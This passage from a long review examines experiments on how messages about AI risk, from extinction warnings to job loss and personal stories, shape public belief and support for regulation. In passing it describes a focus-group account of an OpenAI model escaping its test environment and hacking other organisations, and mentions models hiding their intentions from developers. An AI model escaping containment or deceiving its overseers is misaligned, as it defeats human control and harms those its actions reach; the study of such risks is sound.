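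The best-known recent example in AI is the scenario *AI 2027*, whose title many readers took as its forecast. According to Transformer's *The worst (and funniest) AI takes of 2025*, lead author Daniel Kokotajlo later said that the team's timelines were already longer than 2027 at publication and had since become a bit longer. The writer of *Consider chilling out in 2028*, a post on the forum LessWrong, wondered whether the team had chosen a short timeline to scare people, and worried that this would exhaust readers and amount to crying wolf. Someone who was apparently one of the scenario's authors replied that the date was sincere, and that they now put the chance at 50% by the end of 2028. Both statements can be true, since co-authors can disagree, but readers who knew only the title couldn't have known that.

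AGI timelines also move in both directions. According to 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2025?*, they became much shorter in early 2025, after OpenAI released its first reasoning models, and longer again later that year. Kokotajlo's group reminded readers in the subtitle of its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* that it had promised to update both ways. According to eWeek's *How AI Progression May Be Buying Humanity Time*, one update to *AI 2027* did not try to predict if or when AI might destroy humanity. Good forecasters should revise their forecasts as evidence comes in, but each revision gives opponents something to quote.

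Two White House officials dismissed the whole argument for imminent AGI after one underwhelming product. When OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed many people in August 2025, the adviser Sriram Krishnan called the idea of imminent AGI harmful and "now effectively proven wrong", and his colleague David Sacks said the "Doomer narratives" had been wrong. Obsolete's *The Doomers Feel Undeterred*, which introduces interviews with AI safety researchers, quotes both remarks. No deadline had passed, not even 2027, and AI progress in 2026 has made the officials' verdict look premature.

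This is not evidence that the forecasts reduced support for the safety movement. Sacks was a venture capitalist and Krishnan a technology investor, and both sided with people who saw regulation as the greater danger. They might have opposed strict rules regardless of the forecasts. In *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, the critic Gary Marcus argues more broadly that exaggerated warnings could leave nobody listening when true AGI arrives. Neither he nor others who share this worry offer measurements of trust, and no experiment on AI appears to have tested whether such warnings reduce it.

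Some advocates avoid this difficulty by not relying on a date. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told Obsolete that the case for concern "isn't about imminence". Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, said that AGI at any time in the next 30 years would be reason enough for many people to work on the problem now. A missed date can't disprove such arguments, but they give a busy legislator less reason to act this session. Giving up early dates might be a serious loss if they won much more support, but Menon and Zhang detected no extra support from them in their experiment.

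The people who read the 2026 version in that experiment could help answer the question about trust. That year is almost over, and most of them presumably still have jobs. If a researcher could find them again and show both them and the people who read the 2060 version a new forecast, the difference in belief between the two groups would directly measure how much a passed date reduces trust in later forecasts.

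## Comparing catastrophe warnings with other messages about AI

Menon and Zhang described the same danger but varied its date. Campaigners more often have to choose between warning that AI might wipe out humanity and talking about lost jobs, unsafe chatbots and biased decisions, which people can already see around them. Experiments that compare such messages give only indirect evidence about whether closeness matters, because losing a job differs from extinction in kind as well as in how near it feels.

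### Does talk of extinction distract people from present harms?

Some critics think extinction warnings distract from AI's more immediate problems. A 2023 editorial in *Nature*, quoted in the reply *Big bang, low bar*, urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, a committee of the UK House of Lords said that fears for human existence were exaggerated and must not distract policymakers from problems such as cyberattacks and disinformation.

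*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks this charge into steps. In one version, talk of extinction increases hype and investment in AI, which distracts from the harms AI already causes. The paper questions both steps. The success of ChatGPT may have brought in the investment, which may then have made people worry about extinction. More hype also does not necessarily reduce attention to present harms. The paper finds another route more plausible, in which technology executives resist regulation and call for self-regulation instead.

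It is easier to test whether the warnings distract ordinary people. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three preregistered experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five news headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read five about its immediate harms or five about its benefits, and a control group read none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* to keep the tone the same.

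Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how large their impact would be. The table shows how the ratings of people who read the extinction headlines differed from those of the control group.

| Rating | February 2024 (3,000 Americans) | May 2024 (1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons) | June 2024 (4,800 Americans) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
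| AI's capability to cause a catastrophe (1–5) | +0.28 | Not asked | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harms (1–5) | +0.18 | Not asked | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harms (1–10) | Not asked | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harms (1–10) | Not asked | −0.42 | +0.11 |

After the researchers corrected for the number of tests, only the two increases for catastrophe and the February increase for immediate harms were significant. The June result for catastrophe was weaker when participants answered on a ten-point scale.

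The only sign that reading about extinction distracts people from immediate harms came in May, when those who had read about it rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower. The difference narrowly missed significance after the correction and did not recur in the larger June experiment. Judging by the published p-values from June, reading about extinction probably did not lower ratings of either the likelihood or the impact of immediate harms by more than about 0.2 points on the ten-point scale.

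If anything, frightening news about one AI danger made people slightly more inclined to believe in others. *Study Report*, by Travis M. for the website Clearer Thinking, describes a similar pattern in a survey of 403 American adults. Participants rated their concern about 16 AI problems, from deepfakes to superintelligence, and those who worried more about one tended to worry more about the rest, with an average correlation of 0.48. Many people seem to have a general unease about AI, and worrying about one danger doesn't seem to make them worry less about others.

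Whichever headlines they had read, Hoes and Gilardi's participants thought AI was much more capable of causing immediate harms than a catastrophe, and that immediate harms were more likely. But they rated the impact of the two about equally, even though catastrophe includes the end of humanity. Similarly, Schubert and colleagues found that few people see extinction as uniquely bad.

The experiments can't fully settle whether catastrophe warnings distract from present dangers, because participants could rate every danger highly, whereas legislators have limited time and governments have limited budgets. The 2026 review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* makes this point, accepting that the result counts against distraction in individuals but not that it settles what happens to funding or regulators' attention. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming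 than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes claims only that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones. The researchers also asked some participants about AI policies and a petition, but their article concentrates on the ratings of risk, so it is evidence about belief and not about support for a safety law.

### Frightening articles and hopeful ones

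Other experiments have measured support for regulation directly. In May 2024, researchers ran one with 3,165 Americans. Some read a mock news article of about 400 words on either AI's benefits or its risks. Both articles covered the same subjects, including jobs, health care, public safety and education. The control group read only a one-sentence definition of AI.

The article on risks lowered people's ratings of AI's likely effects by 0.80 points on a seven-point scale, and their support for developing AI further by 0.67. Support for federal regulation rose by only 0.21 points, or roughly 0.12 SD. As in the climate trials, belief moved much more than support for a policy. People also agreed more, by 0.31 points, that scientists should understand all the problems that might arise before releasing more AI applications, which is close to a precautionary policy. Readers of the article on benefits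 became more optimistic about AI but did not become less supportive of regulation.

The article on risks described everyday harms, such as students no longer learning to write, so it is evidence of how warnings about such harms affect readers. An earlier experiment, *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, used much shorter messages. Americans who saw a "Pandora's box" message about AI's dangers supported AI less than those who saw a "social progress" message. Adding pictures of menacing AIs from films made no difference. If vivid images matter because they make a danger easier to imagine, these pictures should have had some effect, although film robots may have been too familiar to add anything.

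A catastrophe warning can also be frightening or hopeful in tone. Roniger's *Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk* ("x-risk" is short for existential risk) describes an experiment with 1,200 Americans, done for a master's dissertation at Oxford. Three groups each read a different version of an article about how future AI systems could cause a catastrophe, through misuse or by getting out of control. One version covered only the dangers, another emphasised promising work to reduce them, and a third moved from fear to hope. A control group read no article.

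The fearful article raised perceived risk the most, followed by the mixed one and then the hopeful one. On a scale from 1 to 7, 9% of people who read the fearful article rated the existential risk at 7, compared with 2% of the control group. Readers of the fearful article were also a third as likely as the control group to rate it at 1.

All three articles increased support for a federal agency that would regulate AI the way the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines. Support was highest after the hopeful article, but the differences between the three were not significant. With about 300 people per group, the experiment could easily have missed a gap of 0.2 standard deviations, so the hopeful article may have an advantage. The evidence for one is weak, though, even though the hopeful appeal creates more support according to an automated summary posted under Roniger's report.

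Hope may not explain the hopeful article's result, since people who felt more fear supported regulation more. Roniger attributes the result at least partly to readers finding the article more credible and thinking that regulation would be more effective. The fearful article increased support the most for a six-month pause in some AI development, and people who felt hopeful were less supportive of the pause. A reader who learns that researchers are making progress on safety has a reason to fund and regulate that work, but less reason to stop AI development until it is finished.

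The study used only one article for each tone, so any other difference between the texts could have produced these results. Roniger asks readers to interpret the study cautiously because it tested too many things without firm hypotheses.

The meta-analysis of fear appeals by Tannenbaum and colleagues is much larger but mostly about health. They found that frightening messages moved attitudes, intentions and behaviour by an average of 0.29 SD compared with less frightening messages or no message. Messages were more effective when they also assured people that the recommended action works or that they could carry it out, but those without this assurance still helped. Roniger's hopeful article similarly combined a danger with evidence of ways to reduce it. The two studies therefore don't conflict, and neither suggests that a campaigner has to choose between alarm and a remedy. In Medical Xpress'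 *Fear-based appeals effective at changing attitudes, behaviors after all* (2015), Dolores Albarracín, the meta-analysis's senior author, advised against relying on fear alone and thought that teaching people the skills they need would usually work better.

In their meta-analysis, Tannenbaum and colleagues distinguished between how severe a message said the danger was and how susceptible it made the audience seem, which is roughly social closeness. For instance, a message telling women that one in fourteen will develop breast cancer could stress susceptibility by adding "You also run that risk!" Messages that stressed susceptibility without severity changed intentions and behaviour but not attitudes, while messages that stressed both changed all three. If that held for AI, a warning that made the danger personal without making it look worse would do little for policy support, which is an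 attitude.

A 1965 experiment by Powell, included in the meta-analysis, compared threats to the listener, the listener's family and the nation. The effects were −0.52, 0.84 and 0.01 SD, respectively. Each figure is based on at most 28 people, so this is weak evidence that threats to family are the most persuasive.

The meta-analysis has critics. *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors* describes a long dispute over whether frightening messages work, which Kok and colleagues revived by arguing that they do so only in very rare cases. Fear was measured in only 71 of the 248 samples, so the meta-analysis is better evidence about the effects of frightening content than about the effects of feeling afraid.

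### Ranking eighteen messages against each other

The Seismic Foundation, which wants to mobilise the public on AI risk, has argued that campaigners should stop leading with extinction. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans in October 2025 to find out which would make people most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting their representative. There were three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk.

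The researchers used a method called maximum difference scaling, or MaxDiff, in which a respondent sees a few messages at a time and picks the most and the least compelling. Suppose the messages are A, B, C and D, and the respondent picks A as the best and D as the worst. A then beats the other three, and B and C both beat D. These two choices give the order of five of the six possible pairs, all except B and C. Each respondent answered 15 such questions with messages drawn at random, and each message appeared about 3,500 times in total. A message that people picked as best and worst equally often scores about zero.

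Forced choices produce a clearer ranking than ratings do when people would rate messages almost equally. In the survey by Travis M., for example, people were on average at least "somewhat concerned" about 15 of the 16 problems, including superintelligence, and many neighbouring problems had ratings too close to rank reliably.

Messages about jobs scored highest, messages about children also did very well, and messages about extinction scored lowest. Extinction was the worst or second-worst theme in most demographic groups, although people aged 18 to 24 ranked it fourth out of six. The researchers say that a message's theme mattered more than its tactic, such as telling a story or citing a consensus.

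A ranking can't show whether any message works, because nobody in the test saw no message at all. Suppose three messages would change support for a safety law by these amounts (the numbers are invented):

| Message | Scenario A | Scenario B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Jobs | +9 points | +1 point |
| Children | +8 points | No change |
| Extinction | +6 points | −2 points |

MaxDiff could rank the extinction message last whether the message is useful or harmful. Roniger's comparison with a control group shows that a warning about catastrophe can raise support for regulation, which makes it more plausible that the extinction message is useful.

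The respondents also had to predict what would move them, and people may be poor judges of that. Someone may pick a message about jobs because jobs seem a respectable concern, or because the wording is easier to agree with. Wording had a large effect in at least one case. A single message, about an AI therapist that had made the speaker doubt what was real, lowered the average for mental health, which was about zero without it. With only three messages per theme, one or two badly written messages about extinction could have lowered that theme's average too.

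Trippenbach and colleagues conclude that people respond to what feels concrete and immediate. But the messages they tested differed in topic as well as in how near the danger was. Messages about jobs may have won because unemployment is nearer than extinction, because people find it more believable, or because many already talk about it. To test nearness, the researchers would have needed near and distant versions of the same danger. The middling result for weapons of mass destruction also complicates their conclusion. An AI-assisted attack with such a weapon is the kind of catastrophe that safety rules aim to prevent, and most people have no more personal experience of one than of extinction. Messages about these weapons did best among Trump voters and the oldest respondents, so some audiences respond to warnings of catastrophe when the danger is familiar.

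Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that extinction messages do badly partly because people push away reminders of death, as terror management theory predicts. They add that people underestimate exponential growth, so rapid AI progress seems unrealistic, and that people remember and engage with information more easily when they can relate it to themselves. They acknowledge that they have no direct evidence that these mechanisms operate in messages about AI. The evidence for the terror management explanation is poor even outside AI. Tannenbaum and colleagues tested three of the theory's predictions about messages that mention death, such as that they work better after a delay, and the data supported none of them. Unfamiliarity and disbelief are therefore better explanations for why extinction came last.

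### From a statement to a signature

The largest experiment on messages about AI and jobs, *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026), tried to measure action. It surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in October and November 2024. Some read an optimistic, pessimistic or balanced statement by a fictitious politician about the economic effects of automation and AI, and could not continue until they had correctly answered questions about it. A control group read no statement.

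Even in the control group, 64% thought politicians should intervene. The pessimistic statement raised this by 6.7 percentage points (about 0.14 SD). The balanced statement raised it by 4.0 points, and the optimistic one lowered it by 2.6 points. The pessimistic statement also made people 12 points more likely to mention job losses when explaining their view.

The pessimistic statement raised demand for government action, but none of the statements significantly changed how likely people thought they were to lose their own job to technology. Battiston and colleagues conclude that people were responding to the danger to society, not to themselves. In the survey by Travis M., 55% of people were highly concerned about AI's effects on society and 35% about its effects on their own lives. These results cast doubt on the idea that warnings about everyday harms work because people picture themselves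 as victims, since warnings about job loss can persuade even people who feel safe.

After the statements, respondents could choose one of three Change.org petitions or none. About 43% said they would sign one, but about 3% of all respondents did. The link came at the end of the survey, so some people had probably lost interest. Still, the gap is a reason for caution about any method that asks people what they would do, including MaxDiff.

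The pessimistic statement had no significant effect on willingness to sign, while the optimistic and balanced statements reduced it by 3.0 and 3.5 points. A politician who talked about AI and jobs could therefore increase agreement that something should be done without gaining any signatures, or even while losing some. One possible reason is that the issue doesn't divide people sharply. Among people who signed, 52% chose the balanced petition, 36% the pessimistic one and 12% the optimistic one. The pessimistic statement raised concern about job losses mostly among people who were initially optimistic, which narrowed the gap between optimists and pessimists.

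The researchers could not match signatures on Change.org to the statements people had read, so they could measure effects only on willingness to sign. An effect on actual signing would also be hard to measure, given the signing rate. Reliably detecting a message that raised signing from 3% to 4% would take about 5,300 people per group.

When Battiston and colleagues surveyed 2,991 of the participants again about two months later, they found no remaining effect on policy views. That sample was barely large enough to detect the original 6.7-point effect and could easily have missed one half that size. The second survey also came after Donald Trump's election and the collapse of the German government. Still, reading a statement once is unlikely to change people's policy views for long.

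### Can everyday worries lead to laws against catastrophe?

Seismic's case for leading with everyday harms doesn't depend on people ever worrying about extinction. Trippenbach and colleagues point out that AI ranks low among the problems people consider important, including in Seismic's own survey of five countries, so lobbyists and officials have more influence over policy than voters do. Worries about jobs, children and relationships could make AI more important to voters. Politicians would then have a reason to act because they would face demands from several groups at once.

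The argument's last step is that the resulting laws would also reduce catastrophic risk. After a chatbot contributes to a teenager's suicide, for example, a legislature might require safety tests before release, independent audits, liability for harm and whistleblower protection. These laws would create inspectors and legal powers that a government could later use against more serious dangers. The researchers compare this with how separate worries about air quality, wildlife and energy became a lasting political agenda called "the environment". They describe this sequence as a possible path, not a prediction.

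The strongest objection is that people might stop pushing once they get what they asked for. Age limits may satisfy a parent who worries about chatbots, and retraining may satisfy a worker who fears redundancy, but neither measure makes it harder for an AI system to escape human control. Trippenbach and colleagues themselves warn that the public's concern could end in symbolic bans or parental controls, or that opponents could present the whole subject as a moral panic.

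Even laws with the same name can do different things. Testing whether a chatbot encourages self-harm won't show whether a more powerful model can hide its intentions from its developers, although an agency that runs one test can add the other. Liability is even harder to extend to catastrophic risks, because it makes a company pay for harm afterward, and after a large enough catastrophe there may be no company or court left.

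Battiston and colleagues found that all three of their statements, even the optimistic one, slightly increased support for regulating technology companies, for redistribution and for education. Support for a tax on robots depended more on the message, and was significantly higher after the pessimistic statement than after the optimistic one. People who are alarmed about jobs may want the government to act without having a firm view of what it should do. Campaigners could use that worry to build support for a safety law, but their opponents could also use it to build support for something else.

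A poll about data centres illustrates both possibilities. The AI Policy Institute's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Falls When AI Safety Guardrails are Attached* (2026) reports that 57% of likely voters would oppose a local data centre with no AI-specific rules, while 38% would oppose one with safety guardrails. A supporter of Seismic's strategy can say this shows that people who dislike a nearby data centre also care about AI safety, while a sceptic can say that the guardrails won their consent to more computing power, which could bring dangerous systems sooner. Voters may also have assumed that "safety" covered noise, water and electricity bills. The institute campaigns for AI regulation, and its results vary with the wording of the question. In its *The AI Safety Majority*, support for oversight ranged from 59% to 78% across different wordings.

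Campaigners could also begin with everyday harms and go on to catastrophe. The research firm Engagious tested this in summer 2026 with focus groups of conservative and liberal men and women who recorded their reactions on a dial as they listened. Its *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) recommends starting with present problems such as jobs and harm to children, then moving to a recent incident, possible catastrophes, and finally specific laws.

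In the first round, participants supported six measures, including government tests of AI systems, compulsory incident reporting and a "kill switch", whether or not they worried about catastrophe. This is evidence against the objection that people with everyday worries will support only laws that address those worries. But approving of a law when asked in a focus group is much easier than demanding it, and Seismic's strategy is supposed to produce demand.

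The catastrophe part of the first script worked less well. It relied on warnings from the heads of AI companies, which were fairly convincing to liberals but not to conservatives. In the second round, Engagious replaced them with an account of an OpenAI model that escaped its test environment and hacked other organisations. This made catastrophe seem much more plausible, and many participants, most of whom hadn't heard of the incident, were horrified. The second script also admitted that the danger sounded like science fiction, and replaced the claim that AI makes people dumber with the claim that it dehumanises them. Focus groups are small and participants weren't randomly assigned to the two scripts, so the incident may explain less of the improvement than Engagious suggests.

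If the finding holds, catastrophe messages may do badly in tests like Seismic's partly because they give people no reason to think a catastrophe could happen. In that case, a believable incident could help, even if it happened far away and to strangers.

Making people believe in the danger may not be enough to win over conservatives. In Roniger's experiment, Republicans saw more risk in AI than others but supported regulation less. The conservatives in the focus groups distrusted bureaucracy, so they were more receptive to specific measures than to the idea of "more regulation". Some conservative men also worried that China would carry on without restraint, and most of these men favoured a binding international agreement.

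A coalition built on everyday worries would be harder to hold together in support of a pause in AI development than in support of safety testing. People who fear that AI will take their jobs might welcome a pause. But if it caused a recession, the same fear of losing work would give them a reason to oppose it, while people who feared extinction would still want it.

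## Stories, events and direct use that bring AI or other risks close

Reading a short text about a danger often does little to make it feel nearer. Langlais and colleagues had more success when they asked students to relate climate change to their own lives, but that method requires people to have a relevant experience to draw on. Ashkinaze and colleagues built software that helps people write a story about living through a danger they have never experienced.

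### Writing about a disaster in your own life

Participants using the software, called the As-If Machine, first filled in a form about their lives. For a story about cuts to science funding, they gave their greatest health concern and said what they do on a typical Friday afternoon. For a story about a cyberattack on satellites, they said how much cash they would have if card readers stopped working and whom they would most want to reach if the phones failed.

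A chain of AI programs then turns the answers into a story outline. One writes an opening scene set in the participant's own life, another predicts how the event would affect them, and a third combines these into a plot. The participant sees only the opening scene and continues the story. Whenever they pause, another program suggests the next few words, which they can accept or ignore. Across both experiments, people accepted 4,068 of 23,496 suggestions. Early testers had objected when the suggestion program gave them emotions they didn't have, so the researchers instructed it not to describe the writer's feelings. It therefore mostly added physical detail, and participants wrote about the worry themselves.

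The first experiment took place in April 2026 with 1,007 American adults. In its story, the participant phones to book a specialist and learns that the wait is 14 months, because the hospital lost a federal training grant and now trains fewer specialists. The second experiment took place in August with 894 people. In that story, hackers disable a satellite network, and card payments, phones and navigation fail for days.

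In each experiment, about a third of the participants were randomly assigned to write one of these stories, which took six or seven minutes. Another third read a story by experts on the same subject. The science funding story was about a girl cured of cancer by a new immunotherapy, and the satellite story was a NATO workshop's account of a similar attack. The rest used the software to write about something unrelated, such as meeting a celebrity. Comparing the As-If stories with the expert ones shows whether they work better than ordinary storytelling. Comparing them with the unrelated writing shows their overall effect, apart from any effect of using the software.

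Immediately afterwards, participants said how well they could imagine the effects on themselves and how relevant the issue felt to their lives, as measures of closeness. The As-If stories raised closeness by 0.36 SD for science funding and 0.38 SD for satellites compared with the expert stories. Compared with unrelated writing, they raised it by 0.80 and 0.90 SD. Few text-based climate experiments produced shifts that large.

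Support for the policy didn't follow the same pattern. Support for science funding was 0.16 SD higher after an As-If story than after the expert story and 0.10 SD higher than after unrelated writing, a difference that chance could explain. For satellite security, the corresponding differences were 0.54 and 0.67 SD. For example, participants rated their willingness to vote against a candidate who had cut satellite security at 72 out of 100 after an As-If story, 62 after the expert story and 58 after unrelated writing.

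### How much of the change came through closeness?

The earlier equation splits a message's total effect into the part that comes through closeness (*a* × *b*) and everything else (*c*). Across all participants, people who felt 1 SD closer to the issue were 0.41 SD more supportive of science funding, or 0.62 SD more supportive of satellite security. Using those figures as *b* gives the following results, all in SDs:

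| As-If story compared with | Gain in closeness (*a*) | *b* | Expected gain through closeness (*a* × *b*) | Actual gain in support | Left over (*c*) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Science funding: unrelated writing | 0.80 | 0.41 | 0.33 | 0.10 | −0.23 |
| Science funding: expert story | 0.36 | 0.41 | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.01 |
| Satellites: unrelated writing | 0.90 | 0.62 | 0.56 | 0.67 | 0.11 |
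| Satellites: expert story | 0.38 | 0.62 | 0.24 | 0.54 | 0.30 |

In the top row, the story made science funding feel so much closer that support should have risen by about a third of an SD, but it rose by only 0.10 SD. The 0.23 SD shortfall needs an explanation.

Closeness may have raised support while something else about the story lowered it. Some participants, for instance, didn't believe that anyone would wait 14 months for an appointment. Or *b*, which is only a correlation, may overstate how much closeness raises support. If each SD of closeness raised support by only 0.12 SD, closeness would account for the whole 0.10 SD. Ashkinaze and colleagues give a confidence interval of −0.38 to −0.08 SD for the left-over effect, but the calculation assumes that *b* is causal, so the interval can't rule out an inflated *b*.

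Readers were also randomly assigned to the expert stories, which allows another check. Judging by the published averages, these stories made science funding feel 0.44 SD closer than unrelated writing did, and satellite security 0.52 SD closer. With the same values of *b*, support should have risen by 0.18 SD for science funding and 0.32 SD for satellite security. It changed by −0.06 and 0.12 SD, and neither confidence interval reaches the predicted gain. Both expert stories might have reduced support in some other way, but an inflated *b* is the simpler explanation.

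The As-If story about satellites raised support by more than closeness predicts. It may have persuaded people partly by informing them. The software's instructions for the story included the fact that banks and power grids depend on timing signals from satellites, which few people know. In about a third of the comments on what had worked, people described discovering how much they relied on satellites, often because they never carry cash.

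In four comparisons from these experiments, closeness rose by similar amounts, between 0.36 and 0.52 SD, but the change in support ranged from −0.06 to 0.54 SD. Closeness may well contribute to support, but how much closer a message makes a danger feel is a poor predictor of its effect on support.

### Opinions that have already settled

Ashkinaze and colleagues think that attitudes to science funding moved less because they were already more settled, often along party lines. As evidence, they report that 493 American news stories mentioned "science funding" over two years, while 17 mentioned satellite or space cybersecurity. Political ideology explained 3.9% of the variation in attitudes to science funding and 0.7% of the variation in attitudes to satellite cybersecurity. In their comments, 13.7% of participants in the science experiment indicated that they already held a view or knew about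 the issue, compared with 6.5% in the satellite experiment. The link between closeness and support was also weaker for science funding, even among people who had written about an unrelated subject.

None of this is conclusive. Even for science funding, ideology explained very little, and most participants' comments gave no sign of a settled view. The researchers did not manipulate how settled opinions were. They also changed the questions between the experiments, which may matter more. For science funding, the measure of support combined only two answers: how much American science had benefited the participant, and what share of federal spending should go to the National Institutes of Health, which funds medical research. Neither answer shows whether a person opposes a particular cut. The average preferred share was 17% to 19%, although the real one is below 1%, so many people were probably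 guessing. For satellites, participants answered seven questions about importance, spending and voting. A rough questionnaire can make a message look less effective than it is and also weakens correlations, so the low *b* for science funding could partly result from poor measurement.

The researchers examined several other explanations, including changes to the software, differences between the two groups of participants and a ceiling effect, and found little support for them. The cancer story was more moving than the NATO scenario, but this could explain at most a fifth of the gap in the comparisons with expert stories.

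Familiarity with the issue made a clearer difference. Among people who rated their familiarity with science funding at 1 or 2 out of 7, the As-If story raised support by 0.32 SD compared with the expert story and 0.21 SD compared with unrelated writing. Among everyone else, the effect was almost zero. For satellites, the effect was also larger among less familiar people, but it was substantial in both groups.

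AI catastrophe may resemble both topics. AI is constantly in the news, as science funding often is, but many people may never have thought about how a safety test works or why a company might fail one. If so, a story could change opinions about testing more than opinions about AI in general. Stories would probably change fewer opinions about testing if the parties took opposing sides on AI regulation, so a campaign might achieve more before that happens.

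### What the stories got wrong

People disagreed about whether detail helped. In the science experiment, naming a 14-month wait made the problem vivid, and 29% of the comments on what had worked mentioned such specifics. But 22% of the comments on what hadn't worked called the wait unrealistic. Other participants accepted that waits could be long but didn't believe that science funding was the cause. In the satellite experiment, the most common complaint was that the scenario was implausible, and one participant found it "a bit too doomsday to be believable". The satellite story still worked on average. However, people would probably find an AI takeover harder to believe than an outage, and each added detail, such as the year, the company or the type of failure, gives them another claim to dispute.

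Some stories were also so personal that they obscured the policy. In the science experiment, 13% of the complaints were that the writer had focused on their own predicament and not on science funding. In the satellite experiment, 17% were that the story didn't explain how the attack had happened or how anyone could have prevented it. Similarly, someone who reads a story in which AI shuts down the local hospital might decide to keep spare medicine at home and never think about a law. To connect the shutdown to a law, the story would have to show how a safety test would have caught the faulty system, which experts may dispute.

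Neither experiment was about AI catastrophe, but the satellite scenario is a fairly good model for part of it. An AI-assisted attack on payment systems would disrupt the same parts of daily life, and the narrator would survive to describe it. Writers would have to invent far more for stories about human extinction or AI systems that nobody can switch off, and those stories would lose the familiar details that made the satellite attack feel real.

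The software can make false dangers feel close just as well as real ones. It is open source, and a user can set up a new scenario by writing a short description, such as the researchers' example of a world in which gravity stops working. Ashkinaze and colleagues argue that the software is less risky than material people only read, because participants write the stories and can reject the AI's suggestions. That protection looks weak, though, because people who accepted little of the AI's text changed their attitudes about as much as people who accepted a lot. The researchers also told participants the general scenario in advance, but a less scrupulous user might not. A group that warns the public about manipulative AI would have to be open about using such a tool or risk seeming hypocritical.

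How people felt about AI beforehand made no detectable difference to the story's effect. This is useful for AI campaigners, whose most likely supporters may dislike the technology. But the researchers asked for opinions only once, immediately after the task, so it is unknown whether the gains lasted a week. In the experiment by Battiston and colleagues, a pessimistic statement about AI and jobs had no detectable effect on policy views two months later. Writing about your own life may leave a stronger memory than reading a politician's statement, but these experiments can't show that.

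### An evening about extinction at Harvard

The best-known attempt to measure how an argument about AI extinction changes a live audience's views is much less rigorous. On 11 March 2026, about 180 people attended a public event at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book co-written by Nate Soares. Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that warns about superintelligence. He spoke for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counter-arguments, such as that models trained on human writing might be better at interpreting human values. The audience then asked questions.

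Kestin and Soares (2026) surveyed the audience of a public event before and after it took place (*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*). The main question was how likely future AI was to cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment if companies developed it largely unimpeded. Among the 89 people they could match across both surveys, the median answer rose from 50% to 70%.

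The average answer rose by only about six percentage points, from 50.5% to 56.9%. The median makes the change sound bigger because people chose from seven ranges, and it moved up by one, from 40–60% to 60–80%. Of the 89 people, 54 gave the same answer both times, 29 moved up and 6 moved down.

As with the As-If stories, newcomers changed most:

| Had heard about the subject | People | Moved up | Moved down | Average change |
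| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

The drop among experts came from two people. Kestin and Soares suggest that the counter-arguments may have meant more to people who already understood the subject, but two people are far too few to support that.

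The lack of a control group is a more serious problem. Kestin and Soares calculate that the results were 3,734 times as likely if upward moves were more common than downward ones as if both were equally common. Chance is therefore an unlikely explanation, but the arguments may not have been the cause. People had just listened to a speaker who wanted them to give high numbers, and some may have done so to please him, even though their answers were anonymous. Another 40 people answered the survey before the event but not the one after. If unconvinced people were more likely to skip the second survey, the matched group would look more persuaded than the audience was. The two researchers were also the event's speaker and moderator, and Soares had written the book. They acknowledge Anthropic's Claude for help preparing the manuscript, without saying which parts.

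The audience was unusual too, because people had chosen to spend an evening on a book with that title. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median answer to a similar question was 5%, although they weren't asked to assume that companies would proceed unimpeded. Before the Harvard event, 93% of the matched group already agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, so the event had little room to increase support. Afterwards, 96% agreed, and the share who agreed strongly had risen from 73% to 85%. The survey had no questions about any law, or about whether the danger felt closer in any sense except likelihood.

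A randomised experiment from the same months makes it more plausible that the arguments had some effect. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, mainly tested whether describing AI in human terms changes what people think of it, and found little or no effect. To check that a single session could change opinions at all, they assigned 97 of their 815 American participants to read articles on catastrophic risks and major harms from AI, including one that compared AI's power to nuclear weapons. The views of these 97 changed substantially. Most of the others read neutral explanations of chatbots or recommendation systems, and their views changed little. The questions covered loss of human control, job replacement and whether safety testing works, but not support for regulation.

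Even together, these studies establish less than the As-If experiments do. They suggest that an hour or less of argument can change how dangerous people think AI is, at least briefly and mostly among people new to the subject. They provide no evidence on whether people then want stricter rules.

### Using AI instead of reading about it

Another way to bring AI closer is to have people use it. For *Rage Against the Machine?* (2024), Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia asked 1,041 working-age British adults in July 2023 to improve a badly written work email, judge two opposing texts on universal basic income, and answer questions about a difficult passage. They randomly assigned about half to use ChatGPT and told the rest not to. They expected that seeing how well ChatGPT could do office work would make people more afraid for their jobs.

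People who had used ChatGPT were no more likely than the control group to think that AI or another machine would probably replace them within five years. In the control group, 19% thought so, and the figure was 2.7 points lower among ChatGPT users. The confidence interval excludes a rise of more than about two points. ChatGPT users were also no more likely to expect to lose their job to someone with better technological skills.

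Using ChatGPT did change what people thought about the technology, but in the opposite direction from the one a safety campaigner would want:

| Statement | Agreed in the control group | Change after using ChatGPT |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People like me are likely to benefit from AI | 62% | +9 points |
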